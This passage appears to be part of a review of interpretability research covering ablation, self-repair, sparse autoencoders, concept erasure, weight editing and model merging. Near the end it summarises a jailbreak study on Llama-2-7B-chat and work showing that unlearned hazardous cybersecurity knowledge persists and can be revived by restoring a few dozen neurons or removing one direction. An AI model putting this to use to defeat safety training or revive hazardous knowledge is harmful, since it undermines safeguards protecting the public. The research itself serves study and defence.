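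score(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S

Gong and colleagues measure an effect as the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, weighted by each token's original probability. This doesn't require knowing the right answer. Each component needs two extra runs of the model, one with S and one without.

With the three name movers as S, they ranked the other 141 heads and checked how high the eight known backups came. The score is the chance that a random backup ranks above a random other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablation in the intact model scored 0.60, and AtP\* scored 0.67. Ablation after removing the name movers scored 0.76, and the difference between the two ablation effects scored 0.94. Four of the eight backups were in the top eight heads by conditional co-ablation, but none were in the top 20 by ordinary ablation. Applying the same subtraction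 to AtP\* also gave 0.94, so the gain comes mainly from comparing the two states.

The result depends on which heads are removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much removing them disturbed the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average of 0.40.

One objection is that Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, so the test favours methods that do the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five likely backups using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.98 on this list, compared with 0.44 for ordinary ablation.

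The proof is also limited to scores that measure each component separately. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of each head's output tracked that of the name movers across prompts. This ranking scored 0.93 without removing anything.

The results on other models are weaker. The researchers tested how well eight models could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed the four main induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Then they removed ten more heads chosen by each method. The table shows the total damage divided by the total damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

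| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Ordinary ablation | AtP\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random choice on all eight models but ordinary ablation on only five. Averaged over model families, AtP\* did slightly better than conditional co-ablation (6.86 versus 6.70). More damage doesn't prove that a method found backups, since removing unrelated heads can also hurt performance. A more direct test in GPT-2 small measured how much each head contributed to the repair. Across 12 combinations of main set and prompt type, the average rank correlation between these measurements and conditional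 co-ablation's scores was only 0.12.

The method also needs the main set as an input. In the two-head example, ordinary ablation would not identify A as the head to remove, so a researcher would first have to find it another way, such as by measuring what each head writes to the output.

### Counterweights already at work

Some self-repair may come from later components following the same rule as before, rather than responding to damage. Suppose head A writes 6, and a later neuron D always subtracts a third of whatever A writes. The output is 6 − 2 = 4. Ablating A leaves D with nothing to subtract, so the output falls by only 4. A researcher who expected a drop of 6 might conclude that the model had repaired a third of the damage.

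*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) had already traced part of self-repair to late neurons like D, and part to normalization. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of such counterweights. To test this, they vary how much of a component's signal they remove. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. If a is the component's normal value, m is the midpoint between a and its value on the partner prompt, and v is the replacement value, the dose is

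λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. If the component is 10 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 6 and zero ablation gives a dose of −1.5. This pushes the model towards the wrong answer instead of only removing the signal.

This may be one reason why ablation methods disagree. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", in which the replacement value gives later components misleading information. On the "Mary" and "John" task, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. For the median component, it did 11% as much harm as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, and the rest of the harm from those two methods came from spoofing.

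Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dosed component, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the later component compensates by contributing more as the signal weakens.

The researchers tested this in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the dose of these neurons and measured how 81 later components, mostly neurons, responded. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights. For one Gemma neuron on true statements, the fitted contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. Someone running a standard ablation study might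 conclude that this neuron compensates for the removal, although it was already pushing against the answer in the intact model. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, since the researchers chose components that directly promote or suppress words about truth.

### Switch or counterweight?

A backup that works like a switch should do nothing until the main component is weak enough, and then turn on. A counterweight should respond in proportion to even a small reduction. Halving the main component therefore distinguishes between them better than removing it completely.

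Gong and colleagues' own data suggest that the backups respond gradually. They reduced the name movers' output in steps of 25% and measured how much ablating a backup then lowered the logit difference. Averaged over eight heads, the drop grew almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. However, heads that switch on at different points could also produce a smooth average.

Ahmad and colleagues measured components separately. They fitted a line to each component's response at three doses and used it to predict the response at two doses in between. The typical error was 9% of the component's range. But joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than the line, so the results support a smooth response more than an exactly straight one. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off.

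They also ran the test on GPT-2 small, dosing two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the line, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, and a backup had the next steepest, −0.13. This fits the earlier finding that much of the recovery comes from heads other than the backups.

A negative slope doesn't prove that a head opposes the answer. If head B makes up whatever A lacks, it writes 4 − A, which falls in a straight line as A rises. The same numbers result whether we describe B as a backup that fills a gap or as a constant 4 plus a counterweight that subtracts A. The accounts differ only about components that are unresponsive in the intact model and turn on after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such components would be genuine switches and that their results don't rule them out.

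One candidate is head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they removed all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012 for the same head, too small to distinguish from zero. But they varied only two name movers and measured the head's total effect instead of its direct contribution, so the results may not conflict. Reducing all three name movers in small steps while recording this head alone would help show whether they do.

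If all the backup components respond gradually, a researcher can reveal them by weakening the main components by a quarter, which keeps the model close to its normal state. If some switch on abruptly, the researcher has to remove the main components completely and then score the remaining ones again.

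## When do many small contributions carry the effect?

Backup heads matter mainly after other components have been removed. But many small components can also together produce much of the effect while the model runs normally, because their contributions add up.

### What an SAE leaves out

Replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstructions is a top-k intervention in a learned basis. One common design, the TopK SAE, computes thousands of feature activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The tail is the reconstruction error, the part of the original activation that the reconstruction misses. In practice, leaving out this error raises the model's loss, so it does affect the model's predictions.

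In 2024, Wes Gurnee called SAE errors pathological because they raised the loss more than random changes of the same length did. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes follow-up work in which this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. A plausible reason is that most directions in a large space have little effect on the model, while differences between real activations lie along directions that do affect it. On that reading, SAE errors are ordinary signal that the SAE has missed.

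Engels and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's error is predictable from the activation. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error on 150,000 activations and checked it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. These figures would have been near zero if the errors were noise unrelated to the activation.

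As the SAEs grew with the number of active features held fixed, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict hardly shrank in the middle layers. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. When Engels and colleagues put each part of the error into the model separately, each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so neither part is safe to discard.

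The effect of leaving out the error terms looks much larger in a later measurement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) replaced MLP outputs in Llama-2-7B-chat with the outputs of transcoders, networks like SAEs that approximate what an MLP block computes. On ten samples, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.0014 with the error terms and 46.96 without them.

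The first number is small almost by definition, since the error term contains whatever the features miss. The second is too large to interpret as a share. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly would diverge from the original by at most ln 32,000, or 10.4. A divergence of 47 means the model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Dropping the errors broke the model, much as zeroing a few massive activations does. The transcoders also had only 4,096 features each, and larger ones would probably leave less error. The result shows that these features alone can't reproduce the model's predictions, but it doesn't show how much of any particular behaviour depends on the errors.

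### Many weak votes

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that models such as Llama 3 8B answer short sums by combining small contributions from many neurons in the middle and late MLP blocks. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an operand or a result within some range, and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit it. The study found no single neuron or head that calculates the answer.

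An invented example shows why a very short list of components fails when many small contributions carry the effect. Suppose the model has to complete 47 + 85. One neuron supports every answer from 120 to 139, a second supports every answer ending in 2, and a third supports every answer from 130 to 149. The first neuron alone leaves 20 answers tied. Adding the second leaves 122 and 132 tied, and 132 wins only when all three are active. Each neuron adds the same amount to the logit of 132, but a researcher who added them one at a time and measured accuracy would give most of the credit to whichever came last.

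Arithmetic is still sparse when measured by the share of neurons involved. Nikankin and colleagues preserved most of the behaviour with only 1% to 2% of the neurons in each relevant MLP layer, or roughly 200 per layer in Llama 3 8B. The remaining 98% or so contribute little, so a top-k intervention works well with k in the hundreds per layer. With k equal to five, it would miss nearly all of the effect.

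Facts follow a similar pattern. Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron in layer 28 contributes the same name, "John", to two unrelated topics: the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

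A fact can therefore be spread out and still be readable, but its readability doesn't make a top-1 edit effective. Switching off the "John" neuron to remove the fact about the Gospel would leave the other paths to the answer in place, and might also damage the model's knowledge of the password tool.

### Erasing a concept one direction at a time

Concept erasure tries to remove all the information about something, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from a model's representations. The basis here is a sequence of directions, ranked by how well each one reveals the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

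1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors. Its weights give a direction w.
2. Project w out of every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors.
4. If it still does better than chance, project out its direction too, and repeat.

A good deal of information about the concept often remains after step 2, even though the first direction is the best one for reading it. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates. One class averages +1 on both, and the other averages −1 on both. Within each class, the values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the first coordinate and 2 on the second. The best classifier relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate, with weights of (1, 0.25), and is right 87% of the time. After the researcher projects out that direction, a new classifier is still right 65% of the time. Chance is 50%, so about two-fifths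 of the original advantage over chance remains.

The leftover comes from a mismatch. INLP subtracts along w, the direction that best reads the concept, but the two classes actually differ along another direction, δ = (1, 1). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, avoid the mismatch. For a concept with two classes, and with x measured from the overall average, their method amounts to

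x′ = x − (w·x / w·δ) δ

This edit measures a vector's component along w and subtracts a multiple of δ. It maps both class averages, δ and −δ, to zero, so one step removes the whole difference between them. Belrose and colleagues prove that once the averages are equal, no linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss can beat one that ignores its input. Projecting out the difference in means, as in the refusal experiments, also makes the averages equal, but the LEACE method changes the vectors less.

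Part of the tail of small contributions in concept erasure is an artefact of the method, because INLP may need dozens of directions where one well-chosen edit would do. But that edit is guaranteed only to stop linear classifiers from recovering the concept. For example, if a coordinate is always 1 or −1 for one class and 3 or −3 for the other, with random signs, both classes average zero, but the absolute value still identifies the class. Later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and could recover the concept in this way.

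A classifier can also read information that the model never uses, so a concept that is still detectable after an edit doesn't necessarily affect the model's predictions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether models use part-of-speech information by erasing it at every layer. Prediction loss rose far more than when they erased random directions, which is evidence that the models were using the information.

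### Two results that are easy to misread

*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) uses "tail" in the opposite sense from this report. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called a singular value. The paper's "upper tail" is the strongest 1% of these pieces, which this report calls the top k.

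Deleting the strongest 1% of directions from the query and key weights in nine layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a school math test, from 57.8% to 32.7%, a drop of 25.1 points. For a head with 128 usable directions, this meant deleting two. Random edits matched to the same spectrum lowered the score by 2.6 points. Across four models and five reasoning tests, deleting the strongest directions did more damage than the random edits in all 20 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 18.

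This supports ranking by size, at least for these weights. It shows that the strongest directions matter, although the edited model kept 57% of its original score. Shihab and colleagues say their controls don't prove that these are the only relevant directions.

Two further details qualify the result. Deleting the top 1% of query and key directions raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.10, so perplexity alone would barely have revealed the loss of math ability. The effects of the deletions also overlapped. Separate deletions in the query and key weights, the value and output weights, and the MLP weights lowered math performance by 25.1, 14.7 and 17.2 points, a total of 57, but making all three together lowered it by only 32.4.

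The other result comes from the jailbreak study by Wagle and colleagues, who tried 30 prompts designed to get past the safety training of Llama-2-7B-chat. Four succeeded. For each one, they compared the features active on the attack with those active on a harmless prompt, then set the three strongest newly active features to zero. These three features held about 15% of the newly active signal. The model didn't go back to refusing in any of the four cases.

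Four failed ablations are too few to show that the other 85% carried the attack. An intervention that worked half the time would still fail in all four cases about one time in 16. More importantly, Wagle and colleagues didn't report ablating all the newly active features, so there is no full effect to compare with. That ablation might have failed too. For one of the four attacks, they count only three newly active features. If that count is right, the ablation removed all of them and still had no effect, so something other than the newly active features kept that attack working.

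Wagle and colleagues offer three explanations. The attack may be spread over many features, other features may have compensated, or the three strongest features may have had little influence on the output. The last is possible because they ranked features by activation, not causal effect. Their evidence for compensation is a preliminary analysis that they don't show.

### Evidence that a small set is enough

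Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, make the case against a large tail one neuron at a time. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of everything that earlier neurons and attention blocks have added to the residual stream. Before the activation function, each earlier component s contributes

cₛ (w · uₛ) / Z

where cₛ is the component's activation, uₛ is the vector it writes, w holds the neuron's input weights, and Z is the normalization divisor. Knittel and Pfister rank components by how much this contribution varies across texts. They keep the top few percent, along with the token's embedding, and set all the others to their averages.

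With 5% of the components kept, the patched value was higher for an active neuron than for an inactive one more than 90% of the time in most layers. With a random 25% kept, this fell to roughly 70% to 86%. In the first layer, even 1% was nearly enough, because the token embeddings dominate there.

Even 5% of the components can be a large number. In the last layer of GPT-2 XL, each neuron receives input from about 378,000 earlier components, and 5% of those is nearly 19,000. Knittel and Pfister respond that most of these are inactive on any given text, and they found almost the same accuracy when they kept only the most active 5% of earlier neurons. They also consider their percentages upper limits, because with a better ranking, fewer components might be enough.

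The test has three limitations, however. Setting the tail to its average preserves any constant contribution it makes, so the test shows only that the tail's variation matters little, not that the tail does nothing. The test also uses Z from the intact model. Finally, nobody removed the top 5% alone, so the test shows that the top 5% is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

Errors also build up when the restriction applies to the whole model. Knittel and Pfister imposed it on every MLP neuron in every layer at once. As they kept fewer components, the advantage over ordinary pruning began to shrink between 10% and 5% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, at around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. So a set of components that is large enough for each neuron separately may be too small for the whole model. The largest model they tested had 1.5 billion parameters.

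There is similar evidence for neurons' effects on later layers. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They found that 7.8% of neurons are nearly enough, but that figure left out a group of neurons that the model uses on every token. inneratom-ai finds that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons once this group is counted.

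### Is the density only a matter of basis?

Some researchers suspect that long tails of small contributions mostly reflect a bad choice of units. The best evidence is that changing the units has sometimes shrunk the tail without changing the model. Arora and colleagues found smaller circuits when they measured neurons before the MLP's final matrix, and they conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In the erasure example, a better choice of what to subtract reduced the rounds of projection from two to one.

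In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that much of the apparent tangling in networks came from faults in their architecture, made worse by weak tools. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Even if every neuron is easy to interpret, a network could still need thousands of them to produce one answer, as the work on arithmetic and facts suggests.

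Training can also test whether a tail is necessary. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate, either open or shut, to every connection between two tokens in the attention heads of trained models. They then continued training to shut as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original level. GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its connections open and a loss of about 3.50, compared with 3.48 before. OLMo-7B ended with 0.44% open, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

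The retrained models also had smaller circuits. Up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer.

Draye and colleagues also say that keeping only each token's top k attention connections in a finished model, without retraining, breaks its performance. Together, these results suggest that the original models used their many weak connections even though the task didn't require them. But retraining changes the model, so the small circuit in the retrained model may not describe how the original worked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, lists the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of this approach.

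### Four conditions

A shared direction is the clearest reason for a tail to matter, and researchers have measured it. In the refusal experiment by Siu and colleagues, for example, the pruned blocks together wrote 37% to 50% of the signal. The contributions don't have to agree closely. If n of them each vary with a standard deviation of s, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is

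s √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For 990 contributions with s = 0.02, this is 0.63 if they are independent. A correlation of ρ = 0.01, which would be hard to detect in any single pair, raises it to 2.1, and ρ = 0.1 raises it to 6.3. Scores that rate each component separately don't include ρ.

Redundancy is also well measured in some cases, such as the name movers and their backups, but in others it is a guess. Steering vectors that still work after parts of them are removed at random may be redundant or just stronger than necessary, and the failed jailbreak ablations fit several explanations.

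The evidence that broad tasks have larger tails of small contributions is suggestive but indirect. About 200 neurons were enough for Llama 3.1 8B to choose between a singular and a plural verb. To keep all of a model's next-token predictions nearly intact, inneratom-ai needed about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 in the largest. But the two studies used different models, ways of ranking neurons and replacement values. The verb task is also easier partly because it measures only the logit difference between two verb forms, not the model's predictions for other words. A better test would keep the model and the ranking fixed and add tasks one at a time.

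An unsuitable basis can create a long tail of small contributions, as Arora and colleagues showed for subject-verb agreement. A better basis might remove most such tails, though this is still conjecture. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better basis would make the millions of slightly helpful weights in their tiny model unnecessary, but nobody has yet found one. Until someone does, a researcher working in the current basis has to treat those small contributions as part of the mechanism.

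## Does changing a few weights change what the model knows?

Patching, ablation and steering usually affect only one run of the model. Editing the weights changes every later run, so researchers use weight edits when they want to correct a fact or remove dangerous knowledge permanently. Such edits often change the answer to a test question, but it is much harder to show that the model no longer has the old knowledge.

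### Switching off the neurons for a fact

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that a few MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, express each fact. They scored neurons with integrated gradients on several phrasings of a fact and kept the neurons that scored high on most phrasings. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), Dai's team then checked the result by amplifying or suppressing the chosen neurons to see whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

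The fixed vector that a neuron writes to the residual stream is one column of the MLP block's final matrix. Setting that column to zero permanently silences the neuron on every input. In Llama 3.1 8B, each column has 4,096 weights.

Silencing a handful of neurons rarely removes a fact, because facts are spread across many. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that for 15 of the 18 facts Shone and Dunlap tested, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 273 columns, one per neuron, hold about 1.1 million weights, or only 0.014% of the total. Still, a list of the top ten neurons would miss most of the neurons involved.

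Shone and Dunlap also intervened on the neurons that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Borges was also a famous Latin American writer, so the model apparently still had most of the relevant information and gave the answer that best fitted it.

### Writing a new fact into a matrix

ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces a fact instead of deleting it. It treats the final matrix W of one MLP block as a lookup table. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Space Needle", and Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream in response. ROME first searches for an output v\* that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that the key k produces v\*:

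W′ = W + (v\* − Wk) uᵀ / (u·k), where u = C⁻¹k

C describes how keys vary across ordinary text, and including it reduces the disturbance to other facts. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v\*.

Suppose we ignore C, so that u = k. Let k be (1, 2), and suppose the output has to change by (5, −5). Since k·k = 5, the formula adds this to W:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | −1 | −2 |

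All four weights change, but both rows of the change are multiples of (1, 2), so this is a rank-one update, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. An input at right angles to k, such as (2, −1), gives the same output as before, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

A low-rank update can therefore be defined by relatively few numbers and still change every weight in a matrix. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Hase and colleagues used for their tests, the matrix ROME edits has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67 million weights. ROME computes its update from two vectors containing 20,480 numbers in total, but the update generally changes all of those weights. ROME is selective in which layer it edits. MEMIT, a later method from the group that developed ROME, can edit many facts at once and spreads each update over several layers.

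A rank-one edit can also delete part of an attention head's output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that projecting one direction out of the head's output matrix removes exactly one term from that output. The term's size depends on the input, so an edit that looks harmless on the test prompts may remove a large term on others.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

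Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's token embeddings, which lowered the probability of the correct answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measured how much of the probability returned. On average, restoring early-to-middle layers recovered the most, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default.

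Hase and colleagues tested whether this works for individual facts. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, then editing should work best at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

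where both probabilities refer to the false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.90, for example, scores 0.88/0.98, or 0.90.

ROME's edit success averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

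This comparison is limited because ROME nearly always succeeded, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of finetuning, and set other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. That left more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the same noisy subject that tracing uses.

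They suggest that a transformer builds up information about a fact over many layers, and that a strong edit at one layer can override what the others supply. Tracing measures where the information is during a normal run, but a researcher may be able to overwrite it at a different layer. Tracing still helped ROME by identifying the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. The experiments covered only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

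Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They started from an existing method for making a model more truthful, which trains a classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 best heads out of 1,024, and adds a steering vector to each. With this method, the chosen heads worked much better than 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect.

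When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen heads, and both did about as well as an edit covering every head. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that each matched the full edit, though none of the five had scored well on the classifier test. The chosen heads' original advantage came largely from how the method built its steering vectors.

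This is strong evidence that an edit can succeed without showing where a behaviour is located, although it comes from one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model. Another limitation is that each "single-head" edit wrote through only one head, but its strength depended on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. An edit through a random head could therefore use information that other heads had computed.

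### Keeping the largest changes, or a random tenth

Finetuning trains a model further, and researchers often want to keep only part of the result. The change in each weight is its value after finetuning minus its value before. Two methods from 2023 discard most of these changes in opposite ways.

TIES combines several finetuned versions of the same model. It keeps the largest changes in each version, typically the top 20%, and resets the rest to zero. If a weight rose in some versions and fell in others, TIES picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. The idea is that small changes are mostly unnecessary and would interfere with the other versions.

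DARE ignores size. It drops each change at random with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p). Suppose two changes contribute 3 and 1 to an output, for a total of 4, and p is 0.5. Each survivor is doubled, which gives four equally likely results:

| Changes kept | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | 6 |
| Second only | 2 |
| Both | 8 |

The average is 16/4 = 4, the same as the original total. This works for any number of changes, because each one is kept with probability 1 − p and then divided by 1 − p.

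A correct average isn't enough, since no single result in this example equals 4. If the separate contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, the standard deviation of the total is

√( p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …) )

Suppose 1,000 changes contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 10. After DARE randomly drops 90% of them and multiplies the rest by 10, the total is still about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.95. If one change contributes all 10, the result is 0 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 30. Random dropping therefore preserves the effect reliably only when it is spread across many changes.

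In the DARE experiments, randomly dropping 90% of the weight changes from ordinary finetuning, and sometimes 99%, caused little loss of performance. The random tenth that remained included only about a tenth of the largest changes, so most of the largest changes can't have been necessary. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a few dozen weights store what the model learned in finetuning.

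Large changes may still be more useful than small ones. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the largest 20% account for 44% of their total absolute size, so keeping them preserves much of the effect. No single change dominates, so dropping changes at random works too. TIES and DARE can therefore both succeed on the same model. A fair test of whether the largest changes are special would compare them with an equal number of randomly chosen changes, after rescaling both sets to the same strength. Without rescaling, a random tenth of the changes would typically supply only a tenth of the total, so it might fail only because the edit was too weak.

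The argument also assumes that contributions add, but later layers are nonlinear, and rescaling makes the surviving changes ten times larger at p = 0.9. In the original experiments, DARE stopped working on models that had gone through a long second round of pretraining, where the changes were much larger even before rescaling.

### How many weights does finetuning change?

The answer depends on the kind of finetuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) compares supervised finetuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards. Supervised finetuning left about 5% to 15% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 70% to 95% unchanged. Weights that changed very little count as unchanged.

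Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of the weights. When they repeated the training and allowed only those weights to change, the new model matched the first trained model's test accuracy and had nearly identical weights. This is good evidence that changes too small to be counted were unimportant. Runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms changed many of the same weights, far more than chance would predict.

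These sparse updates changed nearly every matrix in the model, and the change to each had almost full rank. A sparse matrix can still have full rank. For example, adding 1 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes only 0.024% of its weights, but the update has rank 4,096. ROME, by contrast, changes every weight in a matrix with a rank-one update. So a reinforcement learning update can change few weights but many directions, and a top-k method that ranks directions could need almost all of them to capture it.

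Other researchers have looked for small sets of components behind safety behaviour, such as declining harmful requests. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identifies about 5% of neurons as safety neurons, and patching only their activations restored more than 90% of safety performance. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* puts the share at less than 1% of parameters, mostly in attention layers. One percentage is of neurons and the other is of parameters, so they don't necessarily conflict.

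A recovered effect above 0.9 is high and shows that the 5% are sufficient, but the other 95% may still contribute to safety. The safety neurons in the first study also overlapped heavily with the neurons that matter most for helpfulness, though the two behaviours used the shared neurons at different activation levels. The safety neurons are therefore not a separate module that a researcher could edit without side effects.

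### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning methods finetune a model to forget something, usually hazardous knowledge, while keeping its other abilities. Researchers often judge success by the model's score on multiple-choice questions. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been finetuned to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

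According to 凤凰网, the test has 1,987 questions, each with four answers. Some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter, which is what guessing would give. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the answers. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

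That comparison may be flawed, because a model that had never learned the material might also do better than 25% by recognising right answers from their wording. The evidence from neurons is more direct. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original. In several models, they restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their original behaviour, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. A few dozen neurons couldn't have supplied all those facts, so the knowledge must have been elsewhere in the model.

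The neurons also helped show how the methods hid the knowledge. Some methods worked like a backdoor, in which a particular kind of input triggers different behaviour. Here, text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's computation. With two of these methods, the disruption moved the model's activations in a shared direction. Removing that direction raised the proportion of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

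Four other methods let the model compute the answer in its middle layers but suppressed it near the output. They suppressed it partly by raising the activations of neurons that are active on all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

Earlier work had found both patterns. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that RMU, a popular unlearning method, mostly floods the residual stream with noise when the text is hazardous. Removing the noise restored a significant part of the lost knowledge, but not all. *Erase or Hide?* found that several common methods create neurons that push against the right answer while leaving the knowledge itself in place.

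Removing a fact usually means changing many neurons, but suppressing its expression can take far fewer. A top-k edit that lowers a test score to the level of guessing may therefore block the answer without changing the many small contributions that produce it.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

The easiest test is to reword the prompt. Hase and colleagues calculate a paraphrase score the same way as the rewrite score, but on reworded prompts. An edit to "Paris is located in" should also affect "Paris is situated in". But their paraphrases always keep the subject's exact wording, and ROME takes its key from the subject. An edit could pass this test and still fail on "the French capital", because a different phrase can produce a different key.

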